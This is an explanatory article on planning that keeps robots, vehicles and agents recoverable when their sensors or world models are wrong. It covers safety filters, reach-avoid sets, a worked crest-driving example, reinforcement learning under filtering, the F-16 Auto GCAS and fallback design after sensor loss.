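# Planning that keeps a system recoverable when its sensors or world model are wrong

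## What it means to be recoverable when the estimate is wrong

A robot, vehicle or software agent chooses its actions using a description of the world computed from sensor readings and built-in assumptions, and that description can be wrong. A system is recoverable at a given moment if it could still abandon its task and reach a state in which it stays safe. Planning for recoverability means choosing actions that keep such a state reachable in the real world as well as in the system's description. Most of the work comes from control engineering and robotics, where the danger is usually a collision, but the definitions apply to anything that acts, observes the result and acts again.

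The *state* is the set of facts that, together with later inputs, determines what happens next. For a car on a straight road, it includes the positions and speeds of the car and everything it might hit. The car's computer must infer the state, so it works from an *estimate*, the single state it currently treats as true, and sometimes also a *belief*, the range or probability distribution of states it treats as possible. Both come from the *world model*, which is whatever the system uses to infer the present state and predict the effects of its actions, whether an engineer wrote it or training produced it.

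The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, such as a collision. The *nominal plan* pursues the task on the assumption that nothing is wrong. A *fallback* is a prepared course of action that gives up the task and brings the system to safety, such as braking to a standstill. It ends in the *recovery set*, the states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely under a known policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state). A parked car is usually in the recovery set, but a hovering drone is not because its battery runs down. The *recoverable set* contains every state from which a fallback can reach the recovery set without passing through the failure set.

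Many systems enforce all this with a *safety filter*, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would take the system out of the set of states believed safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three designs. In the simplest, the filter simulates one short step of the nominal plan, then the fallback. If the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in the recovery set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. In practice, the simulation starts from the estimated state.

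### The formal definition

Let the system obey x' = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, x' is its rate of change, u is the control input, and w is a disturbance such as wind or a slope in the road. The controller picks u from a set U of possible inputs. No one controls w, but it stays within a known bounded set W. F denotes the failure set.

A set S is *controlled invariant* if some policy keeps the state inside S forever once it starts there. With a disturbance in the equation, the policy must manage this for every w that W allows. A recovery set is a controlled-invariant set that does not overlap F. The recoverable set R then contains every starting state x₀ for which

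- there is a policy such that, for every disturbance signal with values in W,
- the state reaches S at some time T within a fixed horizon, and
- the state stays outside F from time 0 to T.

The policy is chosen before the disturbance is known, so it must cope with every possible disturbance. Researchers in reachability, the computation of which states a system can get to or be forced into, call a set of this form a reach-avoid set. *Back to Base* (2025), a paper on returning a robot safely to its starting region between learning trials, uses the same term.

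Kim and colleagues define the recoverable set for one given fallback, with no disturbance and with the state known exactly. That set can be much smaller than R. For example, a driver might be able to swerve round an obstacle that is too close to brake for, but the state is not recoverable under this definition if the only prepared fallback is braking. The narrower definition is useful because it makes the recoverable set controlled invariant. A fallback that works now still works after the system has followed it for a moment. The recoverable set equals the recovery set when designers allow the fallback no time, and it grows as they allow more.

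The definition refers to the true state x, so checking that the estimate lies in R does not show that the system is recoverable. Checking that every state in the belief lies in R is better but still not enough, because different states may need different fallbacks. Suppose an obstacle is in either the left or the right half of the lane, too close for braking, and the sensors cannot tell which. In each case the system could avoid it by swerving to the other side, but no single swerve works in both. A belief is recoverable only if one fallback, using only the measurements the system will actually have, works from every state in it.

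### A car approaching a crest

A car approaching a crest can be wrong about what is behind it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) simulates this case with a car driving at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and a stationary vehicle that may be behind the crest. The car can brake at 5 m/s² and replans every 0.2 s. Near the crest it sees only 15 m ahead. Its fallback is to brake fully after a delay of one planning cycle, and its recovery set is standstill.

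During the delay the car covers 0.2v metres, where v is its speed. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another v²/(2 × 5) metres. The stopping distance is therefore

d(v) = 0.2v + v²/10,

which at 14 m/s gives 2.8 + 19.6 = 22.4 m. With 15 m of visible road the car cannot stop for a stationary obstacle that comes into view at the edge of its sight. Setting d(v) = 15 and solving for v gives the highest speed at which it can, about 11.3 m/s. The delay accounts for part of this: a car that braked instantly could drive at 12.2 m/s.

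If mist or dirt on the lens cuts the true range to 10 m while the software still assumes 15 m, the real speed limit falls to about 9.0 m/s, but the car's computed limit does not change.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Recoverable with 15 m of sight | Recoverable with 10 m of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 22.4 m | no | no |
| 11 m/s | 14.3 m | yes | no |
| 9 m/s | 9.9 m | yes | yes |

At 11 m/s, the car correctly calculates from its estimate that it is recoverable with 0.7 m to spare, but the estimate is wrong and the car is not recoverable. If a vehicle is stationary behind the crest, it comes into view at 10 m. The car travels 2.2 m before its brakes act and hits the vehicle at about 6.6 m/s.

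On most days nothing stands there, and the car crosses the crest unharmed even though it has lost recoverability. A clean driving record is therefore weak evidence that a car has stayed recoverable. The opposite error slows the car unnecessarily. If the true range is 15 m and the estimate is 10 m, the car slows to 9.0 m/s when it could safely have gone faster. Engineers call this blocking of safe actions *conservatism*.

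### Four ways to be wrong

A planner's options for handling an error depend largely on whether its belief still includes the truth as a possibility. It can when the sensors are noisy or parts of the scene are hidden, but it often does not when a sensor fault goes unnoticed or the world model lacks something relevant.

**Sensor noise** scatters readings around the true value. Suppose the car's estimated speed is 11 m/s but its true speed is 11.5 m/s, so it needs 15.5 m to stop and has only 15 m. With the same error at 9 m/s, the car could still stop in time. Noise therefore matters most near the boundary of the recoverable set, which is where a safety filter intervenes. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, point out that when a filter that relies on the estimate intervenes, the true state may already be one from which the controller cannot guarantee safety. The usual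 remedy is a *margin*, extra distance added to the failure set or the constraints to allow for estimation error. Paudel and Borquez object to a fixed margin because the size of the error changes as the system moves and new measurements arrive, so they include that change in the reachability computation.

When **part of the scene is hidden**, every reading can be accurate and the estimate can still omit something that exists. Nyberg and colleagues list three such collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car that a Waymo vehicle then hit in October 2023, and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, in April 2024, a stopped SUV blocked the view of a car turning left. The injuries were minor, and the reports to the US road safety regulator assign no blame.

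*Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) defines a policy as safe only if its next action avoids collision in every environment consistent with what the robot has perceived so far. Suppose a robot needs more distance to stop from top speed than its sensors cover. In empty space, the optimal plan is to accelerate to top speed straight towards the goal. If the robot follows that plan until it senses an obstacle, it will hit any obstacle that lies far enough from its starting point. Prior information that the space is probably empty does not make the plan safe, since the robot cannot check it in time. This strict standard assumes that obstacles do not move and that the robot always knows its own state exactly. Nyberg and colleagues allow hidden traffic to move, but they have to assume that it obeys the rules of the road, because without some such limit almost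 no speed would be safe.

**An unnoticed sensor fault**, such as the misted lens, may leave the car with an estimate of 15 m of sight, give or take 1 m, when the true value is 10 m. A plan that is safe for every value in that interval can then still be unsafe. An ordinary margin doesn't help much. Taking 1 m off the assumed range lowers the car's speed limit from 11.3 to about 10.9 m/s, when the true limit is 9.0 m/s. Covering the fault would take a 5 m margin, and the normal scatter of the readings would give an engineer no reason to choose one that large.

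A world model that lacks a relevant variable or effect can be wrong even when the sensors are perfect. Suppose the car sees its full 15 m, but the road is slick and the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² instead of 5. If the model treats braking power as a constant, the belief includes no uncertainty about it. At 11 m/s the car now needs 26.4 m to stop, and the highest speed from which it can stop within 15 m is about 8.2 m/s. A designer who foresees the problem can include braking power in the disturbance w and let it vary within bounds. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) describes this treatment of uncertain parameters as robust but potentially pessimistic, because it allows the parameter to jump from one value to another at any instant, which road grip rarely does. The treatment also covers only the effects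 the designer thought of, within the bounds the designer chose.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. One engineer might call mist on a lens a sensor fault, while another might call it a missing weather variable. The distinction is still useful because a planner can hedge against errors that its belief includes as possibilities, but any other error must first be detected or be made harmless by a fallback that does not depend on the faulty part.

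### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics of staying within limits forever owes much to the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, who was thinking about economies rather than robots. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) argued that social scientists were wrong to expect predictive models from mathematicians, because nobody knows an economy's future environment or even all the laws that govern the economy. Optimal control, the standard tool, scores each possible path and picks the best, which presupposes a decision maker with information about the future. Viability theory, which assumes less, keeps only the paths that satisfy given constraints at every instant and works out which controls allow them. In Aubin's account, a system can keep its old control until it reaches the edge of the permitted region. If its motion there points outward, the path ends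 unless the system finds another control or enlarges the region.

A car can be inside the permitted region, well short of a wall, and still be moving too fast to stop in time. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) details two further sets that account for this. The *viability kernel* contains the starting states from which at least one path obeys the constraints forever. The *capture basin* contains those from which at least one path obeys the constraints until it reaches a target in finite time. If the target is the recovery set, the capture basin is the recoverable set for a system without disturbances. The same chapter warns that a discrete-time system can behave very differently from its continuous counterpart. For example, under the equation x' = rx(1 − x), with r positive, every state that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range, but under the step-by-step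 rule that replaces x with rx(1 − x), with r above 4, only a sparse, fractal set of starting states stay in that range.

Roboticists reached a similar idea by defining the states from which recovery is impossible. *Inevitable collision states*, by Fraichard and Asama, defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the system follows. The definition accounts for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles, and the paper applies it to robots with limited sensing that may meet unexpected obstacles. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. Another of his examples is a small aircraft that has flown into a network of caves. If it cannot turn round or stop, every state inside the caves is in the region of inevitable collision,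 even before the aircraft hits anything. So is every state outside from which it cannot avoid flying in.

The region is hard to compute. LaValle reports that no practical method can accurately decide, for systems in general, whether a state lies in it. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* used an algorithm from viability theory to approximate the safe states, but guaranteed safety for all time in only two special cases. This difficulty is one reason to work with a prepared fallback. A planner can show that a state is recoverable by finding one escape that works, whereas it would have to rule out every possible escape to show that a collision is inevitable.

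Mitchell and colleagues used game theory to account for disturbances. They treated safety as a contest between two players, one choosing the control input to keep the system out of the failure set and the other choosing the disturbance to drive it in. The system should avoid any state from which the second player can win. Their method finds these states by solving a partial differential equation called a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. The solution gives each state a number whose sign depends on which player can win from there. The approach builds on earlier calculations of capture regions in pursuit-evasion games. They tested it on two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart, and found that the dangerous region extends many miles in front of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it.

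Where the rules leave a choice, the disturbance gets the advantage, so any error makes the dangerous region too large rather than too small. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In 2005, three variables were easy to handle, and four or five were slow but feasible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) extended the framework to reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, for general nonlinear systems. The definition of R above has this form.

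The Simplex architecture came from software engineering. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes how engineers can use it to install new control software while a plant is running, and demonstrates the method on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. A Simplex system runs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, alongside a simple one that engineers trust. Switching logic monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller before the state leaves the region from which that controller can still keep the plant safe, so the plant's safety doesn't depend on the complex controller being free of bugs.

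The arrangement protects against faulty software, but it relies on the plant behaving as its designers modelled it. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warned that a physical failure can change the dynamics, and that the trusted controller and its switching rule may then no longer suit the plant.

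## Why planning for the expected case and adding a safety check often fails

Many autonomous systems use a planner to choose actions and a safety filter to check them. The planner chooses the best action for the estimate, or for the most likely future, as if it were certain. This is called *expected-case planning* or certainty-equivalent planning. Like the Simplex architecture, this design is appealing because engineers can retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety argument. Problems arise when both components depend on the same estimate, or when the planner doesn't account for what the filter will do.

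### Two components, one estimate

A filter can correct a planner only if it has information that the planner lacks or treats the same information more cautiously. Often the perception software passes the same single estimate to both. In the case of the misted lens, both still use a sight distance of 15 m, so the filter approves 11 m/s although the car is not recoverable. Running the check more often or formally proving that the filter's code has no bugs would not help.

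A planner and a safety filter that use the same estimate are less reliable together than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 decisions, and the filter misses one unsafe action in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one unsafe action in a million decisions gets through. If both failures come from the same faulty estimate, nearly every unsafe proposal passes the filter, and the rate is closer to one in 1,000.

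### Driving at the limit

Errors matter most near the boundary of the recoverable set, and an optimizing planner often takes the system there. In the crest example, the car's target speed is 15 m/s, well above its limit of about 11.3 m/s. The planner's objective penalizes every metre per second below the target, so the planner chooses the highest speed the filter allows, which is the limit. A planner with a target of 8 m/s would never come near the limit, and a small error in the filter would go unnoticed.

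Optimization removes the margin that would have absorbed an estimation error. Suppose a car's estimated sight range scatters around the true one with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the car uses all of its estimated range, it exceeds its true limit about half the time. Leaving 1 m unused reduces that to about 2%.

Comparing many candidate plans adds a subtler bias. If the system's clearance estimate has a separate error for each plan, the plans that look both fast and acceptable tend to be ones whose clearance it has overestimated. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. A filter that uses the same clearance estimates cannot remove it.

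### The crest simulation

A safety filter that interferes as little as possible must wait until the last moment at which the fallback still works, when few manoeuvres remain. A car that could have slowed gently a second earlier then has to brake as hard as it can, and if its brakes are weaker than the model assumes, it has no other option. The system responds even later if it starts computing its fallback only when it needs one.

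Nyberg and colleagues simulated this on the approach to the crest. The car starts at 14 m/s and can see 50 m ahead, as far as the crest. This distance shrinks to 15 m as the car approaches. The cost function penalizes jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and any departure from the target speed of 15 m/s. They compared three versions of one planner, testing each with an empty road and with a stationary vehicle behind the crest.

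| Planner | Vehicle behind the crest | Empty road |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for hidden traffic | Cannot stop in time | Stays close to the target speed |
| Same planner with a safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 s and stops just in time | Brakes hard after about 2 s, then accelerates rapidly until the filter restricts it again |
| Planner that anticipates the filter | Slows early and stops in time | Slows early, and the filter has no need to intervene |

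The planner checks its candidate paths only against visible vehicles, which are modeled as moving at constant speed. In the second version, the filter also checks those paths against every position a hidden vehicle could occupy. The extra check prevents the collision, but the car still drives badly.

At 14 m/s the car needs 22.4 m to stop. It has that much visible road left after travelling 27.6 m, which takes just under two seconds. The shape of the road was known from the start, so the car could have started slowing immediately. A steady deceleration of about 1 m/s², a fifth of emergency braking, would have brought it down to 11.3 m/s by the time its view had shrunk to 15 m.

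The burst of acceleration occurs because the planner's cost function doesn't account for the filter. Once the car has braked, its speed is far below the target, so the lowest-cost plan is to speed up again. The filter allows this until the car reaches the limit, then blocks further acceleration. Control engineers call this repeated switching *chattering*. It is uncomfortable for passengers, and on a real road a car that brakes hard for no visible reason could cause a collision behind it.

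The third version avoids this by applying the check inside the search. It builds a tree of possible speed profiles, five segments deep, covering the next 5 s. A segment stays in the tree only if it meets two conditions:

- it avoids a collision if visible traffic moves as predicted and nothing emerges from behind the crest (the "hope" condition), and
- a fallback from the end of the segment avoids every vehicle that could be there, seen or hidden (the "prepare" condition).

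To keep the tree small, the planner divides the possible speeds into 32 bands and keeps the profile in each band that scores best on the cost function. It then follows the best-scoring complete profile. Fast segments near the crest fail the second condition, so the remaining profiles slow down beforehand, and the cost function needs no special term for hidden traffic.

The planner also keeps the fallback it verified in the previous cycle, and carries it out if the current cycle yields no acceptable profile. A safe course of action is therefore always available, provided that the car starts in a safe state and the computed set includes every position that traffic could occupy. This property is called *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next planning step.

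The evidence is limited to individual runs of a single one-dimensional scenario, in which the car can change its speed but cannot steer. It does not include collision rates over many different roads. The simulation also assumes perfect perception of everything in view. Nyberg and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption by shrinking the assumed field of view by a small margin, but they have not tested this. With a misted lens, the third planner would check its profiles against the same wrong range as the second planner's filter. Anticipating the filter prevents late braking and chattering, but it does not protect against a wrong estimate that the planner and filter share.

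### Counting the cost of future overrides

Earlier work discouraged the planner from triggering interventions by penalising them in its objective. *SHARP* (2021) calls this *shielding-aware* planning ("shield" is another name for a safety filter). The paper is about robots that share space with people, where the filter overrides the plan if a person does something unlikely and dangerous. The planner estimates how likely each of the person's possible actions is, updates those estimates as it observes the person, and weighs normal progress against the risk of triggering a heavily penalised emergency manoeuvre.

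For example, suppose that passing close to a pedestrian saves 2 s. In one case in 20, the pedestrian steps out and the filter forces an emergency stop, which the designers score as a 60 s delay. That averages to a 3 s penalty per close pass, which outweighs the 2 s saved, so the car should pass at a greater distance. A planner that ignores the filter counts only the 2 s saved and passes close.

In simulated driving with human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the shielding-aware planner outperformed one that ignored the shield. Both used the same method to infer what people intended, so better prediction does not explain the difference. Nyberg and colleagues object that the approach handles only road users the car can see and scales poorly with the number of road users and the length of the planning horizon.

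A crude planner with a separate safety filter can be good enough, without more complex planning, when the filter has accurate information and its interventions barely hurt performance. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) tested an aggressive controller that drove to its goal while ignoring the human nearby. The controller alone was unsafe in a very high share of simulated runs, but with a separate shield it was always safe and took only slightly longer to reach the goal. The shielded controller was also significantly faster than a model-predictive controller, which repeatedly optimizes a short sequence of future actions. The shielded robot could still stop in the middle of an intersection, so the researchers also tested a fallback that treats the intersection as a no-stop zone, and this version was always safe too.

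### A theorem in favour of separation

A stronger result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a suitable filter need not reduce long-run performance as long as the policy trains with the filter in place, even if the policy has no information about the filter.

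Their setting is a Markov decision process. In state s the agent takes action a, receives reward r(s, a) and moves to a random next state s′ whose probabilities depend only on s and a. The agent maximizes its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. It must also stay out of the failure set with probability one. Let Ω* be the largest controlled-invariant set outside the failure set, and let A_safe(s) contain the actions from which every possible next state lies in Ω*. A filter φ is *perfect*, or least restrictive, if for every state in Ω*

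- φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s), and
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

It therefore blocks exactly the unsafe actions. The agent trains in a *filtered* process, where it proposes an action a but the environment responds to φ(s, a). The theorem guarantees that the system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the agent proposes. It also guarantees that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary processes of this kind converges on the filtered one. Its third guarantee is that if a policy's value is within ε of the optimum in the filtered process, running it through the same filter achieves a value within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

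The proof of the last claim is short. The value V of the best safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

In the filtered process, the maximum is over all actions, but φ(s, a) replaces a on the right-hand side. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes exactly the values in A_safe(s). The two equations therefore have the same maximum and, because γ is below 1, the same unique solution.

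Chattering is consistent with the theorem. The agent receives the reward for what the filter did, so if the reward penalizes sudden braking, training discourages proposals that lead to it. A planner designed without the filter and fitted with one afterwards gets no such training, and the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not limit how long training takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot had to either reach a goal among four pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. They used two filters, both with a learned fallback. The first simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback for up to 100 steps, and accepted the action if the robot came to rest. It allowed no violations in either task across five training runs. The second used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe. It allowed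 some violations, though fewer than two standard learning methods without a filter. The policies trained with filters matched or exceeded those methods in final reward. With the simulating filter, the robot also learned the circling task substantially faster, probably because it wasted less time on unsafe attempts.

### Where sensor error breaks the proof

The theorem assumes that training starts inside Ω*, that the rewards are bounded, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. The last assumption is the most demanding, because a perfect filter needs the true state s as its input. A real filter computes φ(ŝ, a) from an estimate ŝ, so its output is safe for ŝ but may lie outside A_safe(s), as it does for the car with the misted lens. The guarantee of staying in Ω* fails at the first such mistake. The argument for optimality also fails, because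 the filter no longer maps proposals onto the truly safe actions.

Convergence becomes doubtful because two situations with the same estimate can develop differently if they differ in something the estimate leaves out. The next estimate therefore does not depend only on the current one and the action. A fault that appears after training also changes how the estimate relates to the world, so a policy that was optimal with a clean lens may no longer be optimal with a dirty one. Even with perfect sensors, the theorem's guarantee can fail if the world model is wrong, because the designer uses that model to work out which actions belong in A_safe(s). The zero-violation result does not test any of these problems, because the filter predicted the robot's motion by simulation and the robot itself was also simulated.

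In principle, a designer could treat the belief as the state and require the filter to accept only actions that are safe in every state the belief includes. The theorem could then apply again, as long as the belief included the true state. Computing such a filter would be very hard. Even when the true state is known, Oh and colleagues report that the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and their two tasks had 40 and 72 observation dimensions.

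### Policies prepared for interventions

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy gains from training through its filter. The filter learns to predict the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then behaves as safely as possible. It changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the predicted harm at or below zero. If no action achieves that, it moves towards the least harmful one.

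On a simulated circling task like the one above, the full method earned an average return of 19.2 and kept every test run safe. When the researchers trained the policy without the filter's effects, the return fell to 9.0 and only 98.4% of test runs were safe. They suggest that safety fell because this policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made a good filter harder to learn. A new policy, trained with its actions passing through the finished filter, earned 18.5 with no safety violations. These figures come from only three training runs per method, but the gap in return is large.

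The method also worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, walking near areas it had to avoid. The robot was safe in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.

A policy trained through the filter can still go close to the limit, however. In a simpler test, a point moves along a line with limited acceleration. It must stay within one unit of the centre, but the reward is highest two units out. The trained policy "rides the feasibility boundary", as Zhang and colleagues put it, and brakes close to the last moment. This is the right behaviour when the position is known exactly, but when it is uncertain, the policy puts the system where a small error does the most harm. The researchers also demonstrated the controller on a physical humanoid. The controller acted fifty times a second but received only ten laser scans a second, so it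 reused each scan until the next arrived. They did not measure the effects of scanner noise or delay, and they claim no formal guarantee for the learned filter.

A correct intervention can still cause trouble by moving the system into situations that the policy never learned to handle. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. They tested two models and ran each condition 20 times.

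Without a safety filter, both models hit the obstacle in every run. The filter prevented all collisions, but one model then completed each task safely in only 5% of runs, and the other in 40%. The first model had completed the tasks in 30% and 45% of its unfiltered runs, counting those with collisions, so the filter made it much worse at completing the tasks. The training demonstrations showed mostly direct paths, so the model had little relevant training for what to do once the filter had pushed the arm aside.

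To address this, Huang and colleagues varied the demonstrations without increasing their number. Some showed curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way, and others showed the arm going over or around one. Safe success rose to between 65% and 90%, depending on the task, the model and the kind of demonstration. The models never trained with the filter, so varied demonstrations can partly substitute for training on the filter's interventions. They could not replace the filter, because without it one model trained on the varied demonstrations avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

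In these experiments, the filter located the obstacle from real camera and depth images and still prevented every collision. This is encouraging for filters that use estimates, but the tests varied the obstacle and not the quality of the sensing.

### A last-moment check that works in service

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a separate check that acts very late, and it has saved lives. When a fighter aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). The F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet, then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

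*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings-level and pulled up at 5 g. The system is a filter that simulates its fallback, much like those used for robots. It also builds a profile of the terrain ahead by dividing a digital map into strips across the flight path and taking the highest point in each strip. If the predicted recovery path touches this profile, the system starts the recovery.

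Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying a controllable F-16 into the ground. Both organizations helped develop the system, and neither count includes the crashes it failed to prevent. Shapiro reports that in flight tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force was still maintaining the system in March 2026, as a photograph in its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows.

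Several conditions make the late check workable. The ground does not move, and the Air Force can map it in advance. The system compares the map with the aircraft's measured position, so it does not depend on the perception of a pilot who may be disoriented or unconscious. An early version in the 1980s could not detect terrain ahead because its radar altimeter measured only the height directly below. It also helps that the fallback is a single short manoeuvre within the aircraft's abilities, and that there is usually nothing above to hit. A car that brakes or swerves may have other traffic in its way.

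Unlike an optimizing planner, a conscious pilot is trying to avoid the ground and does not steer back towards it after every recovery, so chattering is unlikely. Auto GCAS deliberately waits until the pilot can no longer avoid the collision. According to Aviation Today (2018), the reasoning is that an alert pilot would already have reacted by then. Earlier systems warned pilots soon enough for them to react, which produced so many unnecessary warnings that pilots learned to ignore them.

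Finally, the system can safely switch itself off. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere with the mission, and to prevent collisions. Monitors check its components, and if a recovery might endanger the aircraft, the system becomes inactive and the pilot keeps flying. A driverless car has no human driver to take over, so if its filter switched off whenever the sensor data looked doubtful, the car would lose its protection when it was most likely to need it.

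Auto GCAS can act independently of the pilot, but it still depends on other aircraft systems. An F-16 crashed in South Korea on 6 May 2023 after a partial loss of electrical power 11 seconds into its flight. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the same disruption made the navigation data invalid and disabled both Auto GCAS and the control for starting a recovery manually. The aircraft indicated that Auto GCAS had failed, but the main attitude display, which shows the aircraft's orientation relative to the horizon, gave no warning that its readings were wrong. In thick cloud, the pilot could not reconcile the main display with the standby instrument and ejected 710 feet above the ground. The board named the power loss and the weather as joint causes. A single fault had deprived the pilot of both the main instruments and the system meant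 to protect a disoriented pilot, although the board's finding does not establish that a working Auto GCAS would have saved the aircraft.

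## Choosing a fallback that works without the failed sensor

The F-16 that crashed in South Korea lost its navigation data and its ground-collision protection to the same electrical fault. To keep a fault from disabling the fallback along with the sensor, a designer first works out what the system can still measure after that fault, then looks for a fallback that needs only those measurements. The state where the fallback ends must meet the same requirement, since it is safe indefinitely only if the system can stay there using its remaining sensors.

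### Recovery sets under lost sensing

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) formalizes the requirement that a fallback work without the failed sensor. It considers a robot that relies on a neural network to interpret camera images, and sets no limit on the network's error when the images differ from its training data. The robot keeps a *fallback measurement* y = g(x), where x is the true state and g is a known function. For a drone, y might consist of tilt and velocity from internal sensors. This measurement stays accurate after the fault but does not contain enough information to reconstruct the whole state.

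Time runs in steps here, so f(x, u, w) now gives the next state instead of the rate of change. A set X_R of permitted states is a recovery set under the policy π_R if

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every w in W.

The set is controlled invariant, as any recovery set must be, but the policy that keeps the system inside it receives the reading g(x) instead of the state x. Two states that produce the same reading get the same action, so that action must be safe in both.

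The simplest example is a drone on the ground with its motors off. The set contains all states with zero height and zero velocity, and the policy is to apply no thrust. The policy uses no measurements, so no sensor fault can affect it. A parked drone cannot fly into anything, so losing its obstacle detector no longer matters.

If a drone's camera fails during landing, the drone can climb away. In a simulation by Sinha and colleagues, the camera supplied the drone's position while internal sensors supplied its tilt and velocity. The recovery policy was π_R(y) = ε + Ky, where Ky levels the drone and the small constant ε adds enough thrust to keep it rising. The recovery set includes only states with enough height, presumably because a tilted or sinking drone loses altitude before it starts to climb. When vision failed, the drone aborted the landing and flew into open space, whereas it crashed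 when its controller assumed that vision always works.

The model leaves out the battery and other aircraft. In practice climbing only buys time, and the drone still needs a way to land.

In a second simulation, the drone had to stay inside a box. Without its position it could not keep clear of the walls, so the fallback was to land rather than climb away. A strip of ground represented a busy road, so the recovery set was two landing zones, one on each side of the road. The drone needs no position measurement to stay on the ground in either zone, but to reach one it must know roughly where it was when the camera failed.

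The definition's weak point is its assumption that y survives. The designer has to know in advance which sensors can fail together, and shared power supplies or software make that hard to judge. Choosing a policy that reads as few sensors as possible helps. With five sensors there are 31 combinations of one or more failures, and a policy that reads only wheel speed still works in all 15 that leave the wheel-speed sensor working. The drawback is a smaller recoverable set, because the system can escape from fewer states with so little information.

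### Stop, retreat, hold or hand over

Most fallbacks are versions of four actions, and each can stop being safe for a different reason.

| Fallback | What it assumes | How long it remains safe | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop where you are | Working brakes and a tolerable place to stand | Indefinitely off the road; in a traffic lane, until another driver fails to react | Traffic behind, a level crossing, an ambulance that needs to pass |
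| Retreat, for example by pulling over or climbing away | A clear path and enough sensing to follow it | As long as the destination is safe | An undetected object on the path, no free kerb |
| Hold, for example by hovering or circling | Enough sensing to stay stable, and empty space around | Until fuel or battery runs low | Energy, wind, other aircraft |
| Hand over to a person | Someone available, informed and quick enough | Only while the system is safe without their help | A busy operator, a lost radio link |

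Even stopping depends on sensing, because a car has to steer while it brakes. If a car loses its camera at 11 m/s on a bend with a radius of 50 m, it needs 14.3 m to stop with the brakes from the crest example. If it straightens its wheels, it ends up about 2 m outside its intended path, which on most roads means leaving the lane. Keeping the last steering angle works better, as long as the bend continues.

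A system can fall back on a path it stored before the sensor failed. Duvallet, an engineer at the driverless-truck company Kodiak, describes a truck that does this in *Fallback*. While the truck drives normally, its planner also prepares a path to a controlled stop in a safe location. If a monitor detects a fault, a separate safety computer follows that path. Kodiak tests this on a track by triggering faults on curves and near objects, though Duvallet reports no success rates. Because the path relies on information from before the fault, it gets less reliable as traffic moves, and the truck has to stop before the path is out of date.

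Cruise, a robotaxi company, matched its fallbacks to what was still working, so a car that had lost more capability made a simpler manoeuvre and stopped in a worse place. An investigation report released by Cruise (2024) lists five degraded states. In the third, the car can still pull over to a safe place at the roadside. In the fourth, the main driving system has partly failed, and a secondary system slows the car gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. After a total loss of the main system, the car stops quickly in its lane.

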